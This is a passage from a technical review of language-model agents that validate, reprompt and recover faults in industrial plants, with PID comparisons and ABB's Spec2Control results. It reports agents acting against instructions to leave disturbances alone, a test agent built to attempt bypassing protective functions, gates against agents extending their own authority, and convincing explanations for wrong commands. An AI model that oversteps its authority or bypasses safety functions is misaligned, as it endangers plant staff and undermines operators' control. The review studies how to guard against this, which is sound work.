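The validator may not have been perfect. Vyas and Mercangöz may have counted an action as wrong whenever the validator rejected it, in which case d equals 1 by definition. If the validator had missed 30% of the errors, the final accuracy would have been about 78%. Even a model that corrected every reported error would then have reached only 88%, because the model reconsiders only the actions that the validator rejects.

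A validator can also reject a right action, and the model may then replace it with a wrong one. Let w be the share of right actions that the validator rejects, and b the share of those that the model spoils:

final accuracy = p(1 − wb) + (1 − p)dq

Reprompting then improves accuracy only if

(1 − p)dq > pwb

Reprompting a strong model can correct few errors but could spoil many correct choices. GPT-4o made 552 right choices and two wrong ones, and reprompting corrected one of the two. If the validator had caused the model to change one of the 552 right choices to a wrong one, the benefit would have disappeared. This is a practical danger when the validator is itself a language model. On the simulated chemical plant in *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026), review by a second call to the same model sometimes led to more shutdowns than no validation.

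Final accuracy also counts all remaining errors equally. If the fallback works, the plant never receives a rejected action, so the 62 choices that GPT-3.5 failed to correct would cause delays but no direct harm. An undetected error does reach the plant, so d matters more than q for safety.

### Right decisions, poor temperature control

GPT-4o's final choices were right 99.8% of the time, but the temperature was outside the 25–27 °C range for four minutes longer than with GPT-4o mini.

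| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average time between decisions | 5.7 s | 6.9 s | 4.3 s | 18.8 s |
| Time above 27 °C | 949 s | 499 s | 888 s | 1,163 s |
| Time below 25 °C | 0 s | 432 s | 286 s | 173 s |
| Time outside the range | 949 s | 931 s | 1,174 s | 1,337 s |
| Share of the 40 minutes | 40% | 39% | 49% | 56% |

The main reason is that the accuracy figure measures how well the model follows a rule, and the rule controls the temperature badly. Under the rule, the model switches the heater off only after the temperature has passed 27 °C. The heater is still hot then and the board has no active cooling, so the temperature keeps rising. Even if a model followed the rule perfectly, the temperature would leave the range in every cycle.

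Slow responses made this worse for GPT-4, which answered only about every 19 seconds. The heater keeps its last setting until the next answer arrives. GPT-4 had the worst temperature control despite an accuracy of 96%, and Vyas and Mercangöz attribute this to the delay.

Delay can't explain why GPT-4o did worse than GPT-4o mini, because GPT-4o answered fastest. Some of GPT-4o mini's mistakes may have helped. Switching the heater off at 26.5 °C breaks the rule but reduces the overshoot. The difference could also come from conditions in the room, since the results appear to cover one run per model.

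GPT-4o mini's control was not especially good either. Vyas and Mercangöz rank it first because the temperature's average deviation from 26 °C, the midpoint of the range, was only 0.077 degrees. But the temperature was outside the range 39% of the time, which put it at least one degree from the midpoint, so the average distance must have been at least 0.39 degrees. The reported average is possible only if positive and negative deviations cancelled out.

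### Recovery paths through state machines

The 2025 study's recovery task used finite state machines, which list a plant's operating states and the permitted moves between them. The model had to find a route from a faulty state to normal operation. It received the machine in this form:

```
{0: [1, 2], 1: [2], 2: [0]}
```

State 0 leads to states 1 and 2, state 1 leads only to state 2, and state 2 leads back to state 0. Suppose the plant is in state 1 and normal operation is state 0. If the model proposes going directly from 1 to 0, the simulation finds no such transition, and the validator reports where the path failed. A valid second proposal would be to go from 1 to 2 and then to 0.

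Vyas and Mercangöz generated 20 random machines of each size, from 4 states with 4 transitions to 25 states with 300. The abstract gives 180 machines, but the tables list ten sizes, which makes 200. Each model got up to five reprompts per machine. The first two rows below are averages over the ten sizes.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | LLaMA 3.2 (3B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid path at first attempt | 93% | 84% | 53% |
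| Valid path within five reprompts | 100% | 100% | 61% |
| First attempt, 25 states | 80% | 85% | 25% |
| Within five reprompts, 25 states | 100% | 100% | 30% |
| States beyond the shortest path, 25 states | 0.45 | 1.10 | 2.95 |
| Average time, 25 states | 4.3 s | 3.0 s | 36.9 s |

This is an ideal case for a validator, because comparing a path with the list of transitions finds every invalid move (d = 1 in the formula) and never rejects a valid one (w = 0). The two OpenAI models corrected all their errors. However, the results for GPT-4o mini on the smallest machines are inconsistent, because 25% of its first paths were wrong and all were eventually right, but the table gives an average of zero reprompts.

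The largest machines were also easier than their size suggests. They had 25 states and 300 of the 600 possible transitions, so a state led directly to about half of the others on average. The shortest path had an average length of only 2.5. A real recovery procedure might have fewer choices at each step but many more steps, and the experiment provides little evidence of how the models would perform on one.

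### Why retries are not independent

The accuracy formula covers a single reprompt. If every retry had the same chance q of success, then with up to k reprompts it would become

final accuracy = p + (1 − p)dq(1 + c + c² + … + cᵏ⁻¹)

where c = d(1 − q) is the chance that a retry is wrong and the validator rejects it again. Take LLaMA on the 25-state machines, with p = 0.25 and a perfect validator. If each of its retries also had a 25% chance, six attempts would succeed on

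1 − 0.75⁶ = 82%

of the machines. LLaMA reached 30%. Of the 15 machines it failed at first, it solved one in five further rounds.

Some tasks are harder for a given model than others, and a failure is evidence that the task is hard. Suppose LLaMA could always solve 24% of the machines and had a 1.3% chance per attempt on each of the rest. It would solve 25% at the first attempt and 30% after six, as in the experiment. Other mixtures would fit the results for 20 machines equally well, but a constant 25% chance per attempt would not. For the same reason, *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) predicts the success of repeated attempts from a distribution of chances instead of one average.

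Cui, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RetryRoute*, prove a general version of this. Let m be the average chance of success over the tasks still unsolved, and v the variance of that chance between tasks. After one more failure, the average chance falls to

m − v / (1 − m)

In the LLaMA example, m is 0.25 and v is about 0.178, so a single failure reduces the chance that the next attempt succeeds from 25% to about 1.3%. Across six image-editing models, Cui and colleagues found that a retry after a failure succeeded 17–53% as often as a first attempt. A different model often succeeded where the first had failed, which suggests that switching models for a late attempt may also work better in a control loop than retrying the same one.

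The proof assumes that the model learns nothing from the rejection. In a reprompting loop it should learn something, and good feedback can raise the chance again. Without new information, retries are even less likely to succeed than the formula suggests. The 2025 study set the models' sampling temperature to zero, which makes them choose the most likely answer almost every time. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026), which tests small coding models, notes that at that setting an unchanged prompt produces an identical program on every attempt. LLaMA's new prompts included an instruction to avoid the paths it had already tried, but most of its retries repeated one.

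The content of the rejection therefore matters. Vyas and colleagues recommend telling the agent which limit its action would break, by how much, and through which actuator. They give no measurements, but Jiang and colleagues' results support the idea. After ten rounds of detailed feedback, Llama 4 Maverick had solved 73.3% of a set of competition mathematics problems, nearly 27 percentage points more than when it was told only that its answer was wrong. Every model they tested still levelled off below the accuracy it would have reached by using all the feedback, usually after two to four rounds of fast improvement.

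### Would ordinary graph search do better?

An obvious objection to the recovery experiment is that computers have been able to solve this problem exactly for decades. Breadth-first search starts at the faulty state and lists every state one move away, then two moves away, and so on until it reaches the target. It looks at each transition at most once, so searching a machine with 300 transitions takes a tiny fraction of a second. It always finds a shortest path if one exists, and otherwise proves that there is none. GPT-4o took about four seconds, was at first wrong on a fifth of the largest machines, and sometimes chose a longer route than necessary. The validator already had the complete list of transitions, which is all the search requires, and the actor's prompt listed breadth-first search among the actor's skills.

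The 2026 tutorial replies that a fault in a real plant changes which transitions are possible, and engineers may not have listed every fault and its effects in advance. The relevant information may be in an operator's note, a procedure or a piping diagram, which a language model can interpret but a search algorithm can't. Vyas and colleagues also concede that an agent is unsuitable when a rule base already covers the problem, when the faults are few enough for fixed responses, or when the process needs a reaction within milliseconds.

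This is a good argument for using a language model to interpret the fault, but not for letting it choose the path. If a maintenance note records that a pump vibrates above half speed, a model could work out which operating states need the pump at full speed and mark them as unavailable. Ordinary search could then find the best remaining path, and an engineer would only need to check the model's interpretation. The 2025 experiment gave the models the correct list of transitions from the start, so it didn't test fault interpretation, the part of the job that might require a language model.

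### Two heaters against a PID controller

The second half of the 2025 study compares language models with a PID controller, the standard method for keeping a temperature, pressure or flow at its setpoint. A PID controller calculates its output u from the error e, the difference between the setpoint and the measurement:

u = K₁e + K₂∫e dt + K₃ de/dt

The three terms respond to the present error, its accumulation over time and its rate of change. Engineers tune the constants K₁, K₂ and K₃ for each process.

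The task was to keep the average temperature of two heaters at a setpoint while a fan cooled one of them. The model proposed a power between 0 and 0.3 watts for each heater for the next 30 seconds. One validator checked that the action would bring the average temperature closer to the setpoint, and another checked the power limits. The table shows the time-weighted average distance from the setpoint. GPT-3.5 and the PID controller ran on both the physical heaters and the digital twin, and the other models ran only on the twin.

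| Controller | Average error, physical heaters | Average error, digital twin | Temperature reprompts on the twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| PID | 0.76 | 0.21 | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.03 | 0.62 | 19 |
| GPT-4o | – | 0.82 | 32 |
| GPT-4o mini | – | 1.29 | 13 |
| LLaMA 3.2 | – | 1.88 | 3 |
| LLaMA 3 (8B) | – | 2.12 | 2 |

The abstract describes the language models' performance as similar to PID control, which is generous. GPT-3.5's error was 35% larger than the PID controller's on the physical heaters. On the twin, its error was almost three times the PID controller's, even though it was the best of the language models there.

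The abstract also says that removing the reprompting loop revealed its critical role, but the paper gives no control results without the loop. The reprompt counts can't replace those results. The LLaMA models received the fewest temperature corrections but had the largest errors, which suggests that the validator accepted many poor actions. The validator's test was weak because an action passed if it moved the average even slightly towards the setpoint.

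The models also made physics mistakes. One proposal gave both heaters equal power although one was already hotter, which overheated it further. Another calculation ignored heat losses. At 0.291 watts for 30 seconds, the heater would receive 8.73 joules. It needs 2 joules to warm by one degree, so without losses its temperature would rise by 4.4 degrees. But a heater of this size that is already 12.5 degrees above room temperature loses about 0.15 watts to the air and 0.08 watts by radiation. This leaves about 0.06 watts, enough to warm it by slightly less than one degree in that time.

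When Vyas and Mercangöz compared one such forecast with the correct solution of the heat equations, it was 0.09 degrees too high after 3 seconds and 3.31 degrees too high after 30. In another case, the model tried to cover the whole 30 seconds in a single step and subtracted a loss in watts from an energy in joules. Errors like these are a good reason to leave the prediction to a simulator, which does this calculation reliably, and to let the model choose only what to simulate.

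### How much time the loop has

The language models had an advantage on the digital twin because the simulated heaters paused while the model was working. *Beyond LLM Serving* (2026), a study of models that control robots, points out that a real system keeps running, so every delay makes control worse.

In the physical trial, a decision took 34 seconds on average and up to 73, although each action was meant to last 30 seconds. On the twin, the average was 12 seconds. Vyas and Mercangöz explain that the heaters kept running on the previous command during the loop, so the sensor readings no longer matched the expected state. The mismatch led to more reprompts, which took more time and let the temperatures drift further.

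For a loop with up to k reprompts, the worst case has to satisfy

(k + 1)(time per proposal + time per check) < time before the fallback must act

Suppose a proposal takes 4 seconds, a simulation takes 10, and a tank will overflow unless the fallback acts within 60 seconds. The first attempt and five reprompts would take up to 84 seconds, so there is time for only three reprompts. A symbolic check that takes almost no time would allow all five in about 24 seconds. Vyas and colleagues therefore suggest allowing many attempts with symbolic checks and few with simulations. They also suggest stopping early when the same kind of failure recurs, which makes sense because later attempts achieve little.

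An accepted action can also be out of date by the time it reaches the plant. For example, the simulation may have started with a tank 80% full when the tank is now 88% full. Rerunning the fast symbolic checks on current readings just before sending the command would catch some of these cases.

Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, compare a slow answer to a delayed signal and a failed request to a lost message, after which the previous setting stays in force. Both are familiar problems in control engineering. They recommend using the language model as a slow supervisor above a fast conventional controller. For the two heaters, a PID controller would hold the temperature from second to second, and the model would change the setpoint only when needed. If the model answered late, the PID controller would keep the heaters at the old setpoint, whereas in the 2025 experiment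 a late answer left them running at a fixed power.

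## Recovery from plant faults

A process plant has two automatic responses to trouble. Conventional controllers adjust valves and heaters to hold each temperature, pressure and level at its setpoint, and an independent safety system shuts the process down when a reading reaches a dangerous limit. Recovery falls between these two responses. Someone has to notice the fault, find its cause, decide how to return to production or shut down in an orderly way, and carry out that plan without breaching a limit. For example, they may start the standby pump when a pump fails, or run the plant more slowly when a heat exchanger deteriorates.

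Fault-tolerant control systems recover from plant faults automatically. They work well for faults that engineers anticipated, because engineers can program and certify a response in advance. Operators handle the other faults, and may have to piece together the relevant facts from piping diagrams, procedures, interlock lists and maintenance records while dozens of alarms are sounding. The main argument for using a language model here is that it can read the same material.

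### Which faults suit an agent

In their tutorial, Vyas and colleagues distinguish recovery problems by what the agent must choose. In one kind, it chooses a route through the plant's operating modes. Their example is a mixing module that fills three tanks and empties them into a fourth. If the main pump fails or its line clogs, the agent should switch to a bypass pump. If a sensor fails, the main route still works, so switching would be an overreaction. A symbolic validator is enough for this kind of problem because the permitted transitions and the pumps and valves for each mode are already recorded.

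In other cases the agent changes setpoints while the conventional controllers keep running, and the validator needs a simulation to check whether the plant can reach the new setpoints. Many plants need a change of mode followed by new setpoints. The software then has to track whether the validator rejected the mode or the setpoints, or the agent may abandon a good mode because of a bad setpoint.

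Using a language model is easier to justify for choosing setpoints than for finding routes, which ordinary graph search can do. Choosing to reduce production instead of requesting more cooling requires some understanding of the plant, although a conventional optimiser with a good plant model could make the same trade-off.

### From a detected fault to a tested plan

*From Detection to Action* (June 2026) covers the whole process, from detecting a fault to acting on it. Vyas and colleagues divide the operator's work among six components. They call each one an agent, but only the planner and the component that chooses the actions always use a language model.

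A monitor compares sensor readings with fault-free behaviour and identifies the fault. The planner then queries a knowledge graph, a database of linked entries on the plant's equipment, operating modes, limits and known faults. The query returns the entries for the affected process, including the conditions for each change of mode. The planner uses these entries to choose a path to an acceptable operating state. The action component looks up the equipment involved and turns the path into commands, such as opening a valve to 30%, or into new setpoints.

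The digital twin runs these commands with the fault present, and ordinary code checks the result. The plan must satisfy every interlock and operating limit and finish within a set time. The control loops must settle without too much overshoot, and no actuator may move too fast or too often.

If a plan fails, the simulation and the validator produce a structured report of the constraints it broke, any unsafe mode the plant entered and any target condition it missed. The reprompter uses the report to decide which component should try again. A wrong route goes back to the planner, and a badly chosen setpoint goes back to the action component.

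The feedback can come from a template or a model. When engineers know how the models tend to fail, the software selects a template for the violation and inserts it into the next prompt. When the possible causes are unknown, too varied or dependent on context, another language model writes the feedback from the report. Vyas and colleagues do not compare the two methods. Templates are predictable and cannot invent a cause. A model might connect several violations, but it could also explain them wrongly. Including the original report in the prompt with either method would reduce the harm from a wrong explanation.

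### A fouled reactor

The tutorial's other example is a stirred-tank reactor in which the reaction gives off heat. Cooling water flows through a jacket around the tank, and three PID controllers regulate temperature, level and inlet flow. The fault is fouling, a build-up of deposits that makes the jacket worse at removing heat.

In a hypothetical case of jacket fouling, the reaction releases 3 kW at full feed, and the heat falls in proportion to the feed. A clean jacket can remove up to 4 kW at the normal operating temperature, but deposits have reduced this to 2.4 kW. The temperature controller has fully opened the cooling valve, but the reactor keeps getting hotter. The monitor reports fouling, and the agent proposes new setpoints.

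| Proposal | Heat released | Maximum cooling | Verdict after simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the temperature setpoint, keep full feed | 3.00 kW | 2.40 kW | rejected: valve already fully open, temperature still rising |
| Reduce the feed to 85% | 2.55 kW | 2.40 kW | rejected: cooling is 0.15 kW short |
| Reduce the feed to 75% | 2.25 kW | 2.40 kW | accepted |

A symbolic validator would accept all three proposals if the setpoints were within their ranges. The second rejection is more useful to the agent than the first because it includes the size of the shortfall, which lets the agent calculate that the feed must be below 2.4 / 3 = 80%. The accepted plan cuts production by a quarter and leaves 0.15 kW of spare cooling. In the published simulation, the agent also dealt with fouling by reducing the inlet flow.

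The plan may become invalid as fouling gets worse. Once the jacket can remove less than 2.25 kW, the temperature will start rising again. For actions that take effect slowly, the tutorial therefore adds monitoring during execution, which compares the plant's actual behaviour with the prediction.

### Recovery rates in two simulated plants

Vyas and colleagues tested the framework on Python simulations of both examples. The mixing module is modelled on real laboratory equipment, which the agents never controlled. They ran two small OpenAI models ten times each on every fault.

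| Simulated plant and fault | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing module, pump failure | 10/10 | 10/10 |
| Mixing module, pump degradation | 10/10 | 5/10 |
| Mixing module, clogged line | 10/10 | 10/10 |
| Mixing module, sensor fault | 10/10 | 6/10 |
| Mixing module, leak | 10/10 | 10/10 |
| Reactor, fouling | 8/10 | 9/10 |
| Reactor, pump degradation | 10/10 | 10/10 |
| Reactor, cooling valve stuck nearly closed | 10/10 | 4/10 |
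| Total | 78/80 | 64/80 |

The paper gives totals out of 60 for the mixing module, although the five faults account for only 50 runs. The other ten may be the fault-free trials that came before the experiment.

On the reactor, a run counted as a success only if the validator accepted one of the model's proposals within five reprompts. Runs that ended in the fallback counted as failures even if the plant kept operating, so GPT-4o-mini's six failures with the stuck valve do not necessarily mean that the reactor overheated.

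Reprompting helped much more with some faults than with others. On the mixing module, GPT-4.1-mini never needed it. GPT-4o-mini's published recovery rates are consistent with 36 successes in 45 runs that needed correction: all 30 with a pump failure, clog or leak, but only four of nine with pump degradation and two of six with a sensor fault. With the reactor's stuck cooling valve, GPT-4.1-mini needed about two reprompts on average and always succeeded, whereas GPT-4o-mini never recovered from a rejection. Some of the other recovery rates for the reactor do not match the success counts, so the counts are the better guide.

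Many of GPT-4o-mini's errors were unnecessary actions. When the main pump was degraded, it chose the right equipment for the bypass route but often switched on the main pump as well. In this scenario, 71 of its 184 activations were wrong, but it never left out a pump or valve that the route needed. Vyas and colleagues suggest limiting the action component to equipment that the chosen route permits. The knowledge graph already lists the equipment for each state, so ordinary code could look it up instead, which would remove this error altogether.

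Runs took 33 to 52 seconds on average, depending on the plant and model. A single model call took two or three seconds, and retrieval, simulation and repeated steps took up much of the rest. These run times are short enough for many slow processes.

### Preparing the plant's knowledge

According to the tutorial, building the knowledge graph is the largest cost of installing such a system. Engineers have to collect the diagrams, interlock lists, limits and fault catalogues and link them in a consistent form. They can reuse the graph's structure at another plant, but not its contents. A person still has to review anything critical to safety. Even for the fairly small simulated plant in *OperAItor* (November 2026), by Vyas and Mercangöz, the graph needed 680 entries and 1,157 links.

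A small omission in the information given to an agent can keep it from correcting a fault. *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management* (Alhazmi, 2026) tested agents on a simulated chemical plant. In one scenario, the model received a summary that gave the target and measured product composition but not the difference between them. It took no action, although the product was 13.6 percentage points off target. When the summary included the difference, the model corrected the problem in all three runs.

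The tutorial also sets conditions for fitting an agent around a plant's existing safety layers. The language model should never be able to execute a command itself, and the software should log every proposal with its context, verdict and outcome. Engineers should keep the model version fixed and replay recorded faults before accepting an update. They also need a clear boundary between office and plant networks, because text that reaches the model could contain malicious instructions.

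### Events outside the written procedure

In *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems*, Xia (2026) connected agents to a physical modular production system in a laboratory at the University of Stuttgart. The digital twin describes each module's state and functions in text and lets the agent call those functions. The agents wrote plans for 50 production tasks given in ordinary language, and the plans ran successfully in 88% of cases. This result concerns production planning rather than fault recovery, and people monitored the experiments throughout.

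Another of Xia's experiments is closer to fault recovery. In each of 100 test cases, a model read a sequence of events and chose the next command. Some cases followed the written operating procedure, while others were exceptions, such as missing parts or failed sensors. Xia compared each command with a reference answer, and human raters scored the model's stated reason from 1 to 5.

| Model | Correct, standard cases | Correct, exceptions | Reason score, exceptions | Correct, exceptions, after fine-tuning |
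|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 41% | 4.0 | 100% |
| Llama 3 70B | 87% | 50% | 3.8 | 97% |
| Qwen2 7B | 63% | 69% | 4.0 | 97% |
| Llama 3 8B | 53% | 3% | 2.2 | 91% |
| Mistral 8×7B | 34% | 19% | 2.3 | 9% |

The percentages fit a split of 68 standard cases and 32 exceptions, so GPT-4o made no mistakes on the written procedure but got only 13 of the exceptions right. These models are old, and current ones would probably do better.

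The reasons GPT-4o gave for its exception commands averaged 4.0 out of 5, even though most of the commands were wrong. In one published example, a conveyor failed to move forward and the correct response was to alert the supervisor. The model instead ran the conveyor backwards to clear a possible jam, and its reason scored 3. An operator who approved commands because the explanations sounded sensible would let through many errors like this.

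Fine-tuning on examples of events and correct commands raised four of the five models above 90% on the exceptions. According to Xia, this depends on having a representative set of examples. Engineers can collect examples of exceptions they know about, but not of faults nobody has foreseen. Xia therefore treats the agents as assistants under human supervision and recommends conventional PLC control for simple, repetitive work.

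### Whether an action is admissible

*ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) evaluates an agent's diagnosis separately from its proposed action, because an agent can diagnose a fault correctly and still act badly, or be unsure of the diagnosis and still act sensibly by asking for help. The agent submits a structured record of the proposed action that includes its diagnosis, the evidence, the checks it has made, its confidence and a way to reverse the action. The record must then pass five gates.

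| Gate | Question |
|---|---|
| T0 | Is the record complete and valid? |
| T1 | Is the evidence available, current and consistent with the plant's state? |
| T2 | Does the record address the relevant hazard? |
| T3 | Do the agent's authority and the operating procedure allow this action now? |
| T4 | Are the predicted consequences acceptable over a fixed period? |

Two further tiers, T5 and T6, rank the passing actions and keep an audit trail. A record that fails any gate gets no score, so a good explanation cannot make up for a missing permission. This avoids the weakness of the 80% rule for formal properties, under which a program could violate its interlock and still pass.

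At gate T3, an agent may be allowed only to advise, to propose actions for human approval, or to propose actions within fixed limits. It cannot extend its authority by claiming that the situation requires more. Holding, verifying and escalating count as valid actions, and one test case requires escalation.

The first release covers a reactor and a distillation column and includes no model scores. Misra and colleagues also stress that a verdict can be no more reliable than the rules engineers have written for the plant. Vyas and Mercangöz later tested the gates in OperAItor with an agent that deliberately made inadmissible proposals in 20 cases. The gates blocked 12 of them, including four attempts to bypass a protective function and six requests for emergency measures without the required evidence.

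OperAItor's version of gate T4 compares the proposed action with doing nothing. For a variable with an upper limit, the safety margin is

m = (limit − value) / (limit − normal value)

so m is 1 in normal operation and 0 at the limit. The distillation column normally runs at 1.00 bar and shuts down at 1.35 bar. Suppose the pressure would peak at 1.07 bar without any action and at 1.16 bar with the proposed one. The lowest margins are then 0.28 / 0.35 = 0.80 and 0.19 / 0.35 = 0.54. The gate rejects any action that lowers the minimum margin by more than 0.2, so it would reject this one even though the column would not shut down.

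### Five ways of validating, compared

OperAItor simulates a reactor and distillation column that make acetone. Each of its 20 scenarios contains one to three faults, and 18 of them end in a plant stop without an agent. Vyas and Mercangöz tested four models with five kinds of validation. In one set of runs, all the models acted only when something new happened. In another set, GPT-5 nano could act every five minutes while a fault lasted, so it appears twice in the table.

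| Validation | GPT-5 nano, repeated decisions | GPT-5 nano | Qwen3 8B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 13 |
| Review by the same model | 11 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 15 |
| Digital twin | 5 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 12 |
| Gates T0–T3 | 5 | 5 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| Gates T0–T4 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 9 |

The numbers are plant stops out of 20. Simply adding an agent accounted for most of the reduction from 18 stops. When the agents acted only on new events, validation made little difference for the three larger models. Each combination ran only once, so a difference of one or two stops could be due to chance.

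Llama improved most with the gates. In the four scenarios where a single pump failed, it took no action when run without validation, but with gates T0–T3 it started the standby pump within two and a half minutes. Rejecting bad actions cannot alone explain this improvement. Filling in the record, or reading the reasons for a rejection, may have led the model to the right command, but Vyas and Mercangöz caution that the experiment cannot separate these effects.

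Validation mattered more when GPT-5 nano could keep intervening. In one scenario, a drum that collects liquid from the column was leaking. The agent without validation lowered the drum's level setpoint, which drained the drum faster and stopped the plant about 23 minutes into the run. Without an agent, the plant ran for 46 minutes. With the digital twin, the system reduced throughput and the flow of liquid back into the column, which kept enough liquid in the drum until the leak ended.

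The twin accepted the first proposal in only 3% of these repeated decisions, so much of the system's success must have come from revised proposals and its fallback rule. If no proposal restores normal operation, the system applies the one with the best predicted outcome, provided it is better than doing nothing. This is riskier than withholding every rejected action, but it can prevent a plant from stopping.

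In the four scenarios with a loss of condenser cooling, no single permitted action that Vyas and Mercangöz tested kept the plant within its limits. A combination of actions might have worked, but an agent limited to one action should escalate.

The simulated clock stopped while the agents were deciding, so the results don't reflect the time they took. When the pump that returns liquid to the column fails, the plant stops after 6.9 minutes. Mistral with the digital twin averaged 6.8 minutes per decision, so with the time needed to detect the fault, its answer would usually have come too late.

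### When the right action is none

Alhazmi, who works at the chemical company SABIC, tested four model configurations on the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulation of a complete chemical plant. Each configuration supervised 39 episodes. Three of the 156 episodes ended in an emergency shutdown, compared with 15 of 39 under reduced conventional control.

Full conventional control had no shutdowns and made more product, averaging 1,123 cubic metres per episode compared with 987 to 1,058 for the agents. A simple table of alarm responses also avoided every shutdown, so the shutdown results are not strong evidence for the agents. The models' advantage was in diagnosis. Claude Sonnet 5 ended with the right cause in 26 of 39 episodes at high reasoning effort and 27 at low effort, compared with three for the table.

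The agents also intervened too readily. In 60 of the episodes, the plant would have stayed within its limits without help, but the agents acted in 40 of them. Their instructions were to leave such disturbances alone, and they could see a forecast of how the plant would behave over the next six hours if they did nothing.

One of these unnecessary interventions shut the plant down. GLM-5.2 made five changes between hours 4 and 9.6, and every action it applied had passed validation. Together, the changes set off a slow oscillation that drained one of the vessels, and the plant shut down at hour 16.5. The validator had simulated each change separately for six hours, so its simulations could not show the outcome of the whole sequence.

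Alhazmi proposes testing sequences of actions and blocking any intervention when the plant is already heading for an acceptable state. In a pilot with four scenarios, a cautious version of the second rule meant the agent could run the plant without handing over to an operator only 41% of the time, down from 100%.

### What a validator cannot catch

A bad action can pass simulation if the plant model is wrong. In the reactor example, the twin's maximum cooling is 2.4 kW. If the true figure is 10% lower, or 2.16 kW, the reactor still releases 2.25 kW of heat under the accepted plan and the temperature keeps rising. The published trials mostly avoid this problem. OperAItor's twin is an exact copy of the simulated plant, and Alhazmi's validator is given the plant's exact state and the active disturbance. Alhazmi chose this so that nobody could blame the remaining failures on a poor model. With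 exact models, the success rates are probably higher than they would be on a real plant.

Vyas and colleagues suggest allowing for uncertainty in the model. If the reactor's cooling capacity could be anywhere from 2.1 to 2.7 kW, the validator would accept only plans that work at 2.1 kW, which limits the feed to less than 70%. The plant would lose some production, but the plan would still work if the model were moderately wrong.

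A wrong diagnosis can make the simulation wrong in the same way. If the monitor attributed the problem to the temperature sensor instead of fouling, the twin would simulate a clean jacket with 4 kW of cooling, and full feed would pass the check. In OperAItor, a rule-based method ranked a true fault first in only 14 of the 20 scenarios, and GPT-5 nano in 15. But OperAItor's twin copied the plant with its actual faults, so these errors could mislead the agent without affecting the simulation. *From Detection to Action* had the monitor supply the fault and did not study diagnosis.

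The hardest faults to handle are those that change the plant's behaviour in ways nobody has modelled. Vyas and colleagues accept that a digital twin cannot simulate a truly new fault. This weakens the main argument for the approach, because the agent's validator is least reliable for unforeseen faults, where the agent should be most useful.

They address this with a time limit, after which the safety system takes over. This works when the validator rejects the agent's proposals, but a validator with the wrong model may accept a bad proposal, and then nothing triggers the fallback. The fallback also depends on working equipment. In OperAItor, the protective logic can command a hydrogen vent to open fully while a fault limits it to 20%.

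Monitoring the plant after the action partly closes this gap. When the plant's behaviour departs from the prediction, Alhazmi recommends handing control to an operator or to conventional logic that moves it to a safe holding point. In the reactor, the simulation predicts that the temperature will fall at 75% feed. If the temperature is still rising after the predicted time, the software can cut the feed further without identifying whether the cause is fouling, a bad estimate or something new.

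## What industrial use has shown

Automation companies now test language models on the kinds of documents their engineers use, and some sell agents that write control code. The most detailed public evidence comes from ABB, which published its test material along with its scores. Most of the public evidence on commercial products is in press releases.

### Spec2Control

Large process plants run on a distributed control system (DCS), a network of controllers, servers and operator screens. A contractor first writes a control narrative, a prose document of five to more than 500 pages that describes how each part of the plant should behave. Engineers then turn the narrative into control logic. *Spec2Control* (Koziolek, Braun and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that automates this step by generating function block diagrams from the narrative.

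One of their examples is a reactor in a fertilizer plant. Two liquids have to flow in at a fixed ratio, and acid may flow only while the reactor is between 20% and 90% full. The system works through these steps:

1. It splits the narrative into sections, in a way the engineer chooses.
2. The model picks the function blocks that a section needs from a library and identifies the control strategy, such as ratio control.
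3. With a series of separate prompts, the model creates the blocks, connects them, sets their parameters and adds interlocks and alarms. A further call checks that the result is complete.
4. Conventional code converts the model's compact notation into a diagram and works out where to draw everything.
5. The engineer opens the diagram in a programming tool, corrects it and tests it before deployment.

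The reactor's diagram has 11 function blocks, 32 connections and 24 parameters. Because the blocks come from a tested library, the model cannot write a faulty PID algorithm, but it can still connect them incorrectly. If it used the low-level alarm where the high-level alarm belongs, acid would keep flowing into a full reactor even though every block worked as designed.

### Ten plants written by a language model

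No plant ran the generated logic, although the paper's subtitle mentions a multi-plant evaluation. ABB's customer narratives are confidential, so the researchers had a language model write ten new ones, seven from textbook descriptions and three from piping diagrams. The new narratives have 65 sections in total and cover sites such as a refinery, a steelworks and a paper mill. Experienced control engineers checked that they were realistic.

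The researchers also made a reference diagram for each section, which experts reviewed. GPT-5 then generated diagrams without human help. Scripts compared the two sets, and the researchers went through the results by hand.

| What the comparison covered | Correct |
|---|---|
| Control strategy | 100% |
| Function blocks for the strategy | 99.6% |
| Connections belonging to the strategy | 98.6% |
| Alarm parameters | 97.1% |

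The connection score covers much less than it seems to, since it rests on about 207 connections, or roughly three per section, whereas the reactor diagram alone has 32. Koziolek and colleagues excluded "glue logic", the Boolean expressions, timers and arithmetic between the main blocks, because engineers can write it correctly in many different ways. That is a fair reason not to compare it with a single reference diagram, but excluding it means the score does not cover the interlocks or mistakes like the one in the tank program, which checked a button instead of a valve.

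The researchers read the diagrams and report that the model turned the interlocks into correct expressions, but that it sometimes left out safety features, such as a permitted range, or improvised its own logic for them, because the test library had no suitable block. A diagram missing such a feature could still get full marks.

The model got 168 of 173 alarm parameters right. In the other five cases, it invented a value or missed one that was in the narrative. At that rate, a plant with 1,000 alarm parameters would have about 29 wrong ones.

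Koziolek and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test the diagrams on simulated sensors and actuators. Tu and colleagues ran generated programs for 65 tasks based on the same collection, and the best combination of system and model averaged 65.4 out of 100. This does not contradict the 98.6%, because the tasks and scoring were different, but it suggests that running the logic is a much harder test than comparing its main connections.

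Real narratives are also messier than the test narratives, which the researchers had reviewed before use. They can be incomplete, contradictory or written in a local language. ABB also tried the system on commercial projects, including a desalination plant, the water supply of an offshore converter station and an asphalt factory. The paper reports the same quality there for self-contained sections with one control strategy and no sequences, but gives no figures. Each function block library needed its own prompts, and writing them required interviews with experienced engineers. The system did not cover start-up and shutdown sequences.

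### How the labour saving was calculated

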